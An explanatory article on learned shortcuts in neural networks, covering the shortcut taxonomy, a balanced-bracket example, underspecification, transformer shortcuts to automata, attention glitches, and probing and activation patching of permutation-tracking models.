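# Learned shortcuts in neural networks: evidence from formal languages, grokking and in-context learning

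## What a learned shortcut is and why training cannot rule it out

A learned shortcut is a procedure a neural network acquires in training that works on inputs like the training data but fails on other inputs to which the same correct rule applies. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds it examples and gradually changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that compute their outputs in very different ways have the same loss if those outputs match on the training examples.

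Practitioners check the result on a test set, which contains examples they kept out of training. Usually they split one pool of data at random, so training and test examples come from the same source, the training distribution. A high score on such an "in-distribution" test is evidence that the network will do well on further examples from that source. It is much weaker evidence about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from somewhere else, such as strings longer than any in training or X-rays from a new hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

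### The taxonomy of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues gave the term "shortcut" its standard definition. They treat a trained network as a decision rule, meaning any mapping from inputs to outputs, and sort rules by the tests they pass. In their toy example, each image contains a star or a moon. In training, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The rules at each level below are a subset of those at the level before it.

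1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' if any pixel is white" fails on the training images themselves, because moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training set. Some of these overfit: they are right on the training images and wrong on new images from the same source.
3. Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all get this far.
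4. The intended rule, in this case shape, which keeps working on OOD images.

A shortcut is a rule that reaches the third level but not the fourth. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on these images, it relied on location, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in other corners. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. The available shortcuts therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

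They also concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging. People have clear expectations about stars and cows, but nobody can write down the full rule for recognising a cow, so it is hard to say exactly where a network departs from it. Departures are easier to identify with brackets, because the rule can be stated in one sentence.

### A worked example: balanced brackets

The intended rule accepts a string if its brackets are balanced. It reads the string from left to right, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the running total never drops below zero and ends at zero. A simpler rule accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing bracket and has equal numbers of each. Every balanced string passes these three checks, so the only mistake this shortcut can make is to accept an unbalanced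 string.

The shortest string on which the shortcut errs has six symbols. It wrongly accepts a string only if the running total goes below zero somewhere. The first bracket takes the total to 1, so reaching −1 takes two closing brackets, which makes three symbols. The last bracket is a closing one and must bring the total to exactly zero, so the total just before it is 1, and getting there from −1 takes two opening brackets. The two rules therefore agree on every string shorter than six symbols, and at length 6 they differ only on "())(()".

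| Length | All strings | Shortcut accepts | Balanced | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 256 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 70 | 42 | 28 |

For strings of length 2n, the shortcut fixes the first and last symbols and allows any arrangement of the n−1 opening and n−1 closing brackets in between, so it accepts (2n−2)!/((n−1)!)² strings. The number of balanced strings is the Catalan number (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!). The fraction of accepted strings that are balanced is therefore (4n−2)/(n(n+1)), which shrinks roughly as 4/n. It is about a third at length 20 and less than a fifth at length 40.

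Anyone who trains and tests on strings of up to four symbols will see no difference at all. Even at length 10 a careless test hides most of it. The rules disagree on 28 of the 1,024 strings, so on random strings the shortcut scores 97.3%. (Answering "no" every time would score 95.9%, which is why experimenters usually put equal numbers of positive and negative examples in their tests.)

### What trained networks do with brackets

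Most of the networks studied in experiments on learned shortcuts are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a bracket, or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position in the sequence. The lists then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position first computes how much weight to give to other positions and takes in a weighted mix of their contents. This step is called attention, and several units, called heads, carry it out in parallel. A small feedforward network then transforms each position separately. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and not on the length of the input. A recurrent network instead reads one symbol at a time and updates a running state.

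Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers on a version of the bracket example. The training strings had even lengths up to 40. Half were balanced and half had unequal numbers of the two brackets. They left out every string with equal numbers in an unbalanced order, such as "))((", so that plain counting and proper balancing both fit every training example. Their counting rule is looser than the shortcut above, since it ignores the first and last symbols. The models had one, two or three layers and differed in the number of heads, the random seed and the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small during training.

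All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 of the strings they had left out of training, all of which the intended rule rejects. Sixty-six models accepted all 1,000, as a model that only counts would, and 61 of those had a single layer. Only three models rejected all 1,000, and another 25 rejected at least 90%. Changing only the random seed shifted out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case.

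On the new strings, eighteen of the single-layer models answered by the first symbol alone, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these models cannot have been using it in distribution. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar inputs. If they are right, a network may apply a rule to unfamiliar inputs even when that rule does not fit the training data.

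### Why the data leave the choice open

The general point follows from counting the functions that fit the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions from n possible inputs to k possible outputs. After m observations, k^(n−m) functions still agree with everything observed, and at any unobserved input, equal numbers of them give each of the k outputs. In the paper's example, a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and the observations are that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. One is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. Another is x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken modulo 19, which sends 0 to 9. For brackets, a training set with no string of length 6 leaves 2^64 ways to label the 64 strings of that length, including those given by the intended rule and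 by the shortcut.

This argument is limited because it treats all functions alike, and no training method does. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes the remedy as a soft inductive bias, which combines a model flexible enough to represent almost anything with a preference among the solutions that fit equally well. His example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit every point, and the penalty selects the line. Real training discards nearly all of the 2^64 labellings in a similar way.

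But the preference has to come from outside the data, and nothing guarantees that it favours the intended rule. A preference for simplicity may even work against that rule, since counting needs one comparison at the end of the string, while balancing needs a check at every position. What counts as simple also varies. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it depends on the language used to describe the functions, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues, weight decay pushed two-layer models towards balancing and one- and three-layer models towards counting.

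Examples that fail to separate two rules can still influence which one a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained the bracket models, 100 for each of three data sets. On the original data, the models rejected on average 31% of the equal but unbalanced strings. The other two data sets included added strings that both rules reject. When the added strings would have been balanced without two extra closing brackets at the end, the figure dropped to 0.4%, and all 100 models used the counting rule. When the added strings had counts that were off by two and a running total that spent more steps below zero than above it, the figure rose to about 50%. Choosing the mix of examples therefore gives a trainer some control, but only a trainer who already knows both rules can tell which one the mix favors.

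Systems built for practical use have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The retrained models had similar in-distribution scores, but their scores on tests of specific practical requirements varied more.

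D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the misleading cue improves in-distribution accuracy. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carries information that the rest of the image may lack, so the best possible predictor for those images has to use it, and every well-trained model would share the defect. With the brackets, a model that balances correctly does no worse on the training objective, and some seeds produce one. In both cases, more data from the same source does not help.

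### Three settings where the correct rule is known

Research on exact rules concentrates on a few kinds of task, including automata. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time and looks up its next state in a fixed table. For example, a parity counter has two states and switches between them whenever it reads "toggle". A bracket checker is also an automaton, but only if the nesting depth is limited, since unlimited depth would require unlimited states.

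Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, coined the word to describe this behaviour in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. When a network was trained on half of all equations for division modulo 97, its accuracy on those equations was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

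In-context learning (ICL) means picking up a task from examples in the input, such as solved cases in a prompt, with no change to the weights. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a common laboratory version. Each input sequence lists pairs of x and y related by a hidden linear function, plus some noise, and the network has to predict y for a new x. If training uses only a limited number of hidden functions, a network can do well by recognising which one produced the examples, but it will then fail on a new function.

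These models are tiny. Li and colleagues' transformers have between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and Power and colleagues' have about 400,000. Experiments on them can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but determining how often it operates in large language models requires evidence from those models.

### Parallel shortcuts, degenerate solutions and degeneracy

"Shortcut" has a second meaning in work on automata. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a network that reproduces T steps of an automaton with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up the toggles across the whole string and the feedforward part can check whether the sum is odd. Such a computation can be exactly right on every input of the given length. Calling it a "parallel shortcut" avoids confusing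 the two meanings. Both meanings apply when a network learns the parallel computation incompletely, and Liu and colleagues found that their trained models generalised poorly to unseen lengths.

A degenerate solution satisfies the training objective without the structure that the objective was meant to teach. The simplest example is a lookup table. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw only memorisation within their training budget, even when they trained on 95% of the equations. A lookup table differs from a shortcut in the taxonomy above because it fails on held-out examples from the same source. Other degenerate solutions come from a loophole in the objective. *Self-supervised* vision models train without labels, for example by giving matching descriptions to related images and predicting the descriptions of hidden parts. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised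 Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a network with the same output for every image reaches zero loss on both tasks, because identical descriptions always match and a constant is easy to predict. The term "degenerate" is used loosely, and *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (2020) classes shortcuts in general as "a form of degenerate learning".

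"Degeneracy" has another meaning in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings produce the same function. It refers to directions in weight space along which the loss changes very slowly or not at all. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, interprets these directions as a sign of how much of a network's capacity the task uses. Degeneracy describes the loss near a solution and does not by itself show whether the solution is correct. Wang and Murfet measure it both in models that check whether brackets balance and in models that count brackets.

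## How transformers replace step-by-step computation with parallel shortcuts

An automaton takes one step per symbol, while a transformer has the same number of layers however long the string is. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain that this makes it difficult for a transformer to track state, because combining the old state with a new symbol takes at least one layer. Each new state therefore lies deeper in the network than the last, until no layers remain. A 16-layer transformer that simulated an automaton one step at a time could process only about 16 symbols. Yet Liu and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers with 16 or fewer layers to handle strings of 100 symbols. They also identified the shallower computations that make this possible.

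### The formal definition

Liu and colleagues work with semiautomata, which are automata without a separate output. A semiautomaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each pair of a state and a symbol. From a starting state q₀, the symbols σ₁, …, σ_T produce the states

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), for t = 1, …, T.

In the parity counter, the symbol 1 toggles the state and the symbol 0 leaves it unchanged, so the state is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. A network simulates a semiautomaton at length T if it outputs the correct sequence of states for every string of that length.

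Formally, a parallel shortcut is a family of such networks, one for each length T, whose depth is o(T), meaning that the depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. This definition alone allows useless solutions, such as a network with very few layers that memorises the answer to every string. The number of strings grows exponentially with T, so the width of that network would too. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially.

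### Composing transitions in pairs

The first construction works for every semiautomaton and needs about log₂ T layers. It treats each symbol as a function from states to states instead of passing a state along. A network can compose two such functions before it has the state they apply to. With three states, the list [1, 1, 2] stands for the function that sends state 1 to 1, state 2 to 1 and state 3 to 2. Applying [3, 1, 1] and then [1, 1, 2] is the same as applying [2, 1, 1].

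The result of composing several functions in order doesn't depend on how they are grouped, so the network can compose many pairs at once. In layer l, each position t composes its own function with the one at position t − 2^(l−1), which is one place back in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. For an input of eight symbols, the table shows the range of symbols whose combined effect each position holds.

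| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

After three layers, every position holds a function that combines the effects of all symbols up to its own. Applying that function to q₀ gives the state at that position. By the same method, 100 symbols take seven layers and a million take 20.

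Transformers suit this procedure well. Each layer needs two attention heads, one for the current position and one for the earlier position. If the position vectors are points on a circle, stepping back by a fixed distance is a rotation by a fixed angle, which a head can store in its weights. The feedforward network then composes the two lists, and its width depends on the number of states but not on the length of the string.

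In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare the resources different networks need for a closely related task, composing k elements of a finite group. A group is a set of reversible operations, such as rotations or reorderings, in which combining any two gives another operation in the set. A recurrent network needs k steps, and a deep network that combines neighbouring pairs needs about log k layers. A two-layer network without attention has to combine all the elements at once, and they prove that it needs a width exponential in k.

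### Counters and memory units

Many automata need even less depth. Liu and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that any finite automaton can be broken into simple parts, somewhat as a whole number can be factored into primes. Solvable automata, a large class, need only two kinds of part: a counter that adds up its inputs modulo a fixed number, and a memory unit that keeps a value until a new one overwrites it. A single transformer layer can simulate either part, because attention can sum over all earlier positions or select the most recent relevant one.

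The parts form a chain in which each part receives the original input and the states of the parts before it. Consider a token on a ring of four cells with two commands, "advance" and "reverse", where "reverse" flips the direction of later moves. The token's final position therefore depends on the order of the commands. A counter modulo 2 tracks the current direction, which depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even. A counter modulo 4 then adds +1 or −1 for each advance, depending on that direction. For the commands advance, reverse, advance, advance, the moves are +1, −1 and −1. They sum to −1, so a token that starts in cell 0 ends in cell 3.

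The depth of such a chain depends on the number of states, |Q|, and not on the length of the string, but it can still be large. The general bound on depth grows as |Q|² log |Q|, and the bound on width grows doubly exponentially in |Q|. For a string of length 100, composing in pairs may well take fewer layers.

Some automata can be simulated with fewer layers than the theorem provides. Liu and colleagues need only two layers to track a token that moves left and right along a line of cells with a wall at each end, regardless of the number of cells, if the network may include a step that takes maxima. The first layer adds up the moves. The second finds the last time the token was at a wall, because earlier moves don't affect its current position.

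### A lower bound that depends on an open problem

The counters and memory units are not enough for non-solvable automata. The standard example is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects, which a network must learn to follow five cups in a shell game. Liu and colleagues prove that no fixed-depth transformer can simulate a non-solvable automaton on strings of every length T if its width grows polynomially with T and its numerical precision grows with log T. The proof assumes that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

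TC⁰ and NC¹ are classes of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth, and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ circuits have gates with two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists expect that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If the classes were equal, fixed-depth solutions for S₅ could exist.

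Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are different was still an open question in late 2026, even though AI systems had settled several famous problems in neighbouring areas. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, are different. That result concerns algebraic circuits, which use additions and multiplications. The Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that these circuits could be much weaker than traditional ones and that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

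### What training finds

Proofs about depth establish which solutions exist, but not that a network can learn them, as Mozer and colleagues note about a similar result. To test whether networks can, Liu and colleagues trained networks modelled on GPT-2 on 19 semiautomata, including counters with moduli from 2 to 8, lines with walls, nested brackets of limited depth and several groups of permutations. They varied the network's depth from 1 to 16 layers and ran each combination of semiautomaton and depth 20 times. The inputs were random strings of 100 symbols, and the network had to output the state at every position. Even an alphabet of two symbols gives more than 10³⁰ such strings, so a network could not succeed by memorising them.

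On each of the 19 tasks, the best run at some depth exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same source. The typical run was often much worse. The table gives the percentage of correct states for the best run, followed by the median of the 20 runs.

| Task | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of nine cells with walls | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
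| Ring of four cells with reversals | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 86.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Even permutations of five objects (A₅) | 46.7 / 30.5 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| All permutations of five objects (S₅) | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 97.2 / 91.3 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Parity has the simplest exact solution of the five, but its median run was unreliable at most depths. Guessing would score about 50% on it. Liu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall during training, sometimes in runs that later recovered. Extra layers did not always help. On a task with three independent parity bits, the best result dropped from 100% with ten layers to 80.6% with sixteen.

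More complicated groups generally needed more layers, in rough agreement with the theory. But the non-solvable group A₅ needed only seven layers for a perfect best run, while the solvable group of even permutations of four objects needed ten to pass 99%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier to learn because each label carries more information. They did not try to distinguish logarithmic from constant depth, and strings of 100 symbols are probably too short for that.

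High accuracy does not reveal which solution a network has learned. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks contain the circuits from their proofs. Their best evidence of such circuits comes from a four-layer network trained on the line with walls. Some of its first-layer heads spread their attention evenly, as a running sum requires. Some last-layer heads put most of their weight on the most recent visit to a wall and none on anything earlier.

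### Parity by counting

The parity construction shows how an exact method can become unreliable when a network learns it from data. Once attention has counted the 1s, the feedforward network has to map each count to "odd" or "even", and standard feedforward units have no built-in notion of alternation. In the proof, the network contains a separate group of four units for each possible count, and together they act as a lookup table. (Units that compute a sine could do the job for all counts at once.)

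Such a table is reliable only for entries with enough training examples. In fair random strings of 100 bits, the expected number of 1s is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 70 or more occurs in about 4 strings in 100,000, so a million training strings would include about 40 of them. If 90% of the test bits are 1s, the expected count is 90, which is 8 standard deviations above the training average, and a million fair strings would almost certainly include none with that many.

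Low counts are much more common than high ones in training because every prefix has its own label. When a string contains 50 1s, the network is also trained on every count from 1 to 49. If a lookup table fully explained the network's behavior, a network trained on fair bits should do well on strings with few 1s and badly on strings with many.

Liu and colleagues tested this with shorter strings. They trained networks on 40-bit strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, so the number of 1s averaged 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. They then varied the share of 1s from 5% to 95%. Accuracy dropped sharply as the share moved away from one half, as the counting hypothesis predicts. But at equal distances from the average, the networks failed more often at low counts than at high ones.

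The probable reason is that the networks had also learned where each count tends to occur. A count of 4 is common at position 8, but at position 40 it is as rare as a count of 36. Fewer than one fair string in ten million has so few 1s by then. When Liu and colleagues shifted the position numbers by random amounts during training, accuracy at low counts improved considerably. The training data therefore need to cover combinations of count and position, not just each count somewhere.

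An LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, was trained for comparison and stayed at 100% accuracy for every share of 1s. To solve parity recurrently, a network only has to learn what each of the two symbols does to each of the two states, and even a short training string usually contains all four combinations. A network that relies on counting the 1s, which the automaton never does, needs training data that cover the whole range of counts.

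Liu and colleagues consider parallel computation a valid way to represent a step-by-step process. They attribute the harm to incomplete learning, writing that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts".

### Longer strings

Longer strings contain both unfamiliar counts and unfamiliar positions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers and an LSTM on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128, using parity and a language with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. The LSTM was perfectly accurate at every length, but the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond length 40.

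Some of that loss comes from position numbers that the network never received in training. Adding a random offset of up to 400 to the positions during training helped a great deal on both tasks, and so did removing the position information altogether. Neither change made the networks perfect, so new positions cannot be the only cause. (Which rules a transformer can carry over to longer strings is a question with its own theory.)

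### Sporadic errors in a one-bit memory

The memory unit, the other building block of the constant-depth solutions, is also hard to learn perfectly. The same researchers (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied it separately in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, using strings in which instructions alternate with bits. "Write" means store the next bit, "ignore" means skip the next bit, and after "read" the network must supply the last stored bit. In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. An attention head can solve this exactly by finding the latest "write".

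The training strings had 512 symbols, and 80% of the instructions, apart from the fixed first and last ones, were "ignore". Transformers could appear perfect on new strings of this kind. The researchers then made rare patterns common by raising the share of "ignore" instructions to 98% or lowering it to 10%. At 98%, the last "write" is typically about ten times as far back as in training. The transformers made scattered errors on both kinds of string, and the error rate varied between random seeds and even within a single training run. A one-layer LSTM reached 100% accuracy in all 100 runs with a twentieth of the training samples.

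Unfamiliar distance cannot explain the errors at 10%, because the right bit is usually close by there. Liu and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could contribute. Attention always gives some weight to every position, so in a long string the irrelevant positions can dilute the relevant one. If attention concentrates on a single position, small errors in the weights can make it the wrong one. Training methods that sharpen attention cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but none eliminated them. Language models with around 10 billion weights, given the task in words with a few examples, also made rare reading errors, which became more likely as the sequence grew longer.

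### When training reveals only some of the states

In most of the automata experiments, the training data included the correct state after every symbol. Text and program code rarely provide such complete labels. In another test, with strings of 100 symbols, Liu and colleagues revealed each state only with a fixed probability and tried progressively lower values. The LSTM remained accurate on both parity and S₅, while the transformers remained accurate on parity but lost much of their accuracy on S₅ when the labels became sparse.

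Partial labels reduced accuracy less than missing labels did. In a separate experiment on strings of 40 symbols, the training data gave only part of the state at each position, such as the first of the five objects in the current order. The best transformers still reached at least 99.6% accuracy in distribution on every such task.

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a setting closer to ordinary language modelling. They wrote records of Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the current arrangement. A model that predicts the next token has to track the arrangement to predict what the program prints. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained language model with about 600 million weights, on records with 64 commands.

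When a print statement followed every command, the model could learn to track simple swaps. Its accuracy fell rapidly as the spacing between print statements grew from one command to four. When the commands were arbitrary permutations, the model did not learn the task. So pretraining on a large body of text did not remove the need for frequent labels, at least in a model this small that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

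Siems and colleagues also trained three models from scratch on arbitrary permutations, each with 280 million weights. One was a transformer. The other two were versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network that updates its memory by multiplying it by a matrix computed from the current input. In one version the matrix can only preserve or shrink parts of the memory. In the other it can also reverse their sign, and a swap requires exactly that. Only this version learned the task, and it continued to work on longer records with wider gaps between print statements. Training can therefore extract the rule from sparse labels if the architecture suits it. (Linear recurrent networks have limits of their own. When the code contains random branches that the model cannot observe, Siems and colleagues show that they can do worse than nonlinear ones.)

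### Writing down each state

Siems and colleagues avoided printing the complete arrangement because a model could then ignore everything before the latest print statement. Liu and colleagues had used that effect as a repair. In their scratchpad method, the input alternates between symbols and states (σ₁, q₁, σ₂, q₂ and so on). During training, the correct states are provided. At test time, the network predicts each state, appends it to the input and continues. Each prediction then requires applying δ only once, which even a shallow transformer can learn to do.

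The scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer strings. The network can still attend to all the original symbols and count them as before, without using the written states. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which reduces attention to positions the further back they are. This bias strongly favors using the latest written state. For parity, a recency bias without a scratchpad would probably not help, since the answer depends equally on every symbol in the string.

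With both changes, the transformers matched the LSTM. Accuracy stayed perfect when the share of 1s changed and when the strings grew to 128 symbols, about three times the training length. This makes the network slower, because it now has to produce T states one after another, while the shortcut processes the whole string in a single pass. Liu and colleagues left the search for shortcuts that are both fast and robust to future work.

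When a language model writes out its reasoning, each written token carries information from the deepest layer back to the first. Mozer and colleagues accept that this gets around the depth limit but consider it wasteful for routine inferences, such as keeping track of which meaning of "bank" a conversation is about. They favour building recurrence into the transformer itself. Looping the same layers several times would not be enough, because the state still moves to a deeper layer with every symbol. Tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires a connection from deep layers back to shallow ones, or from one input step to the next, which generally means giving up some of the parallel training that made transformers practical.

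## Tracking permutations with and without a parity cue

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to follow permutations of five objects almost perfectly, but they could not determine from accuracy alone how the networks did it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal activations of language models trained on the same kind of task and found that some combine the permutations in groups, while others first compute the parity of the answer, which is easy, and then work out the rest.

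### Permutations and their parity

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects. The permutation 231 moves the first object to the second position, the second to the third and the third to the first. The six permutations of three objects form the group S₃, a smaller counterpart of S₅, which has 120 permutations. In the task, a model reads a list of permutations and, after each one, gives the arrangement produced by all the permutations so far. Here is an example with four permutations, starting from ABC.

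| Instruction | Swaps needed | Arrangement afterwards | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | 1 | BAC | odd |
| 231 | 2 | CBA | odd |
| 132 | 1 | CAB | even |
| 213 | 1 | ACB | odd |

A series of two-object swaps can produce any permutation. Many different series produce the same one, but they all have an even number of swaps or all have an odd number, and this is the permutation's parity. To find the parity of the final arrangement, a model only has to count the odd permutations in the list. The list above has three, so the final arrangement is odd and must be ACB, BAC or CBA.

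Choosing among those three is harder because it depends on the order of the instructions. If the first two are swapped, the result is BAC, which is also odd. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prove a general result about groups that explains why parity is such an easy cue to use. For lists of three or more permutations, it implies that a model ignoring their order can always work out the parity of the result, but nothing more. On long random lists, the best such model is right about one time in three on S₃ and one time in 60 on S₅.

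### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues described four algorithms that a transformer might use, including a sequential one and a parallel one. The sequential algorithm applies one instruction to the arrangement in each layer. The parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. Such a parallel algorithm exists for S₃ but probably not for S₅, because S₅ is not solvable.

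The associative algorithm is the pairwise composition that Liu and colleagues used in their proofs. In the example, one layer combines 213 and 231 into 321, and 132 and 213 into 231. The next layer combines those results into 132, which turns ABC into ACB.

The parity-associative algorithm splits the answer into two parts. Early layers compute the parity by counting, and later layers combine the remaining information in groups. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for solving the task this way. They leave the second part loosely specified because different training runs seemed to represent it differently.

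### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. For each layer, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the final arrangement from the activations at the last position of each list. They trained another to predict only the arrangement's parity, and tested both on held-out lists.

The probe's accuracy at each layer depends on which algorithm the model uses. With the associative algorithm, a position covers 8 instructions after three layers and 64 after six, so the probe should succeed on lists up to those lengths. With the sequential algorithm, the lengths are 3 and 6.

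A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network relies on it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Prefix patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Its other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Li and colleagues mainly used a version called prefix patching.

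1. Choose a "clean" list of permutations and make a "corrupted" copy that differs only in the first permutation and leads to a different answer.
2. Run the model on the clean list and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted list, but at one chosen layer overwrite the activations at every position from the first up to position t with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves from the corrupted answer towards the clean one.

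The measure is the normalised logit difference (NLD). For any run, let LD be the log probability of the clean answer minus the log probability of the corrupted answer. Then

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose the model gives the clean answer a probability of 0.90 and the corrupted answer 0.01 on the clean list, so LD is ln 90, or about 4.5. On the corrupted list the probabilities are swapped, and LD is −4.5. If patching brings them to 0.80 and 0.02, LD is ln 40, or about 3.7, and the NLD is 8.2/9.0, or 0.91, so the patch has closed most of the LD gap between the corrupted and clean lists. If patching leaves the two answers equally likely, LD is 0 and the NLD is 0.5. A patch with no effect gives an NLD of 0.

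The choice of measure can affect the result of activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports that when GPT-2 XL was patched, the activations at one word looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Prefix patching locates the effect of the first permutation at each layer. If a model uses the associative algorithm on a list of eight permutations, then after one layer the final answer depends on the first permutation through position 2, which holds the combined effect of permutations 1 and 2. After two layers it does so through position 4, and after three layers through position 8, the last. The restored prefix therefore has to double in length with each layer. The table gives the expected pattern, or signature, for each algorithm.

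| Algorithm | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for parity | Prefix needed to restore the clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Improves linearly with depth | Improves linearly or stays flat | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | First position at early layers, then the whole list |
| Associative | Improves exponentially with depth | Improves exponentially or stays flat | Doubles with each layer |
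| Parity-associative | Improves exponentially with depth | Perfect after a few layers | Depends on the parity of the two answers |

If a model uses the parity-associative algorithm, patching produces the doubling pattern when the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, because only the second part of the computation differs between the runs. When the parities differ, the last position picks up the wrong parity in the early layers, and restoring earlier positions after that cannot fully restore the clean answer. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the results should include a large region where patching restores about half of the clean answer.

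### Two clusters of models

Li and colleagues generated a million different lists of 100 permutations for S₃ and for S₅, and used 90% of them for training. Most of their detailed analysis concerns Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, already pretrained on a large body of text. They also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, starting some from pretrained weights and others from scratch.

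On both groups, the trained models fell into two clusters, one with the associative signature and one with the parity-associative signature. Probing and patching always placed a given model in the same cluster. When the researchers separated pairs of the same parity from pairs of opposite parity, the patching pattern changed as expected in the parity-associative models but did not change in the associative models.

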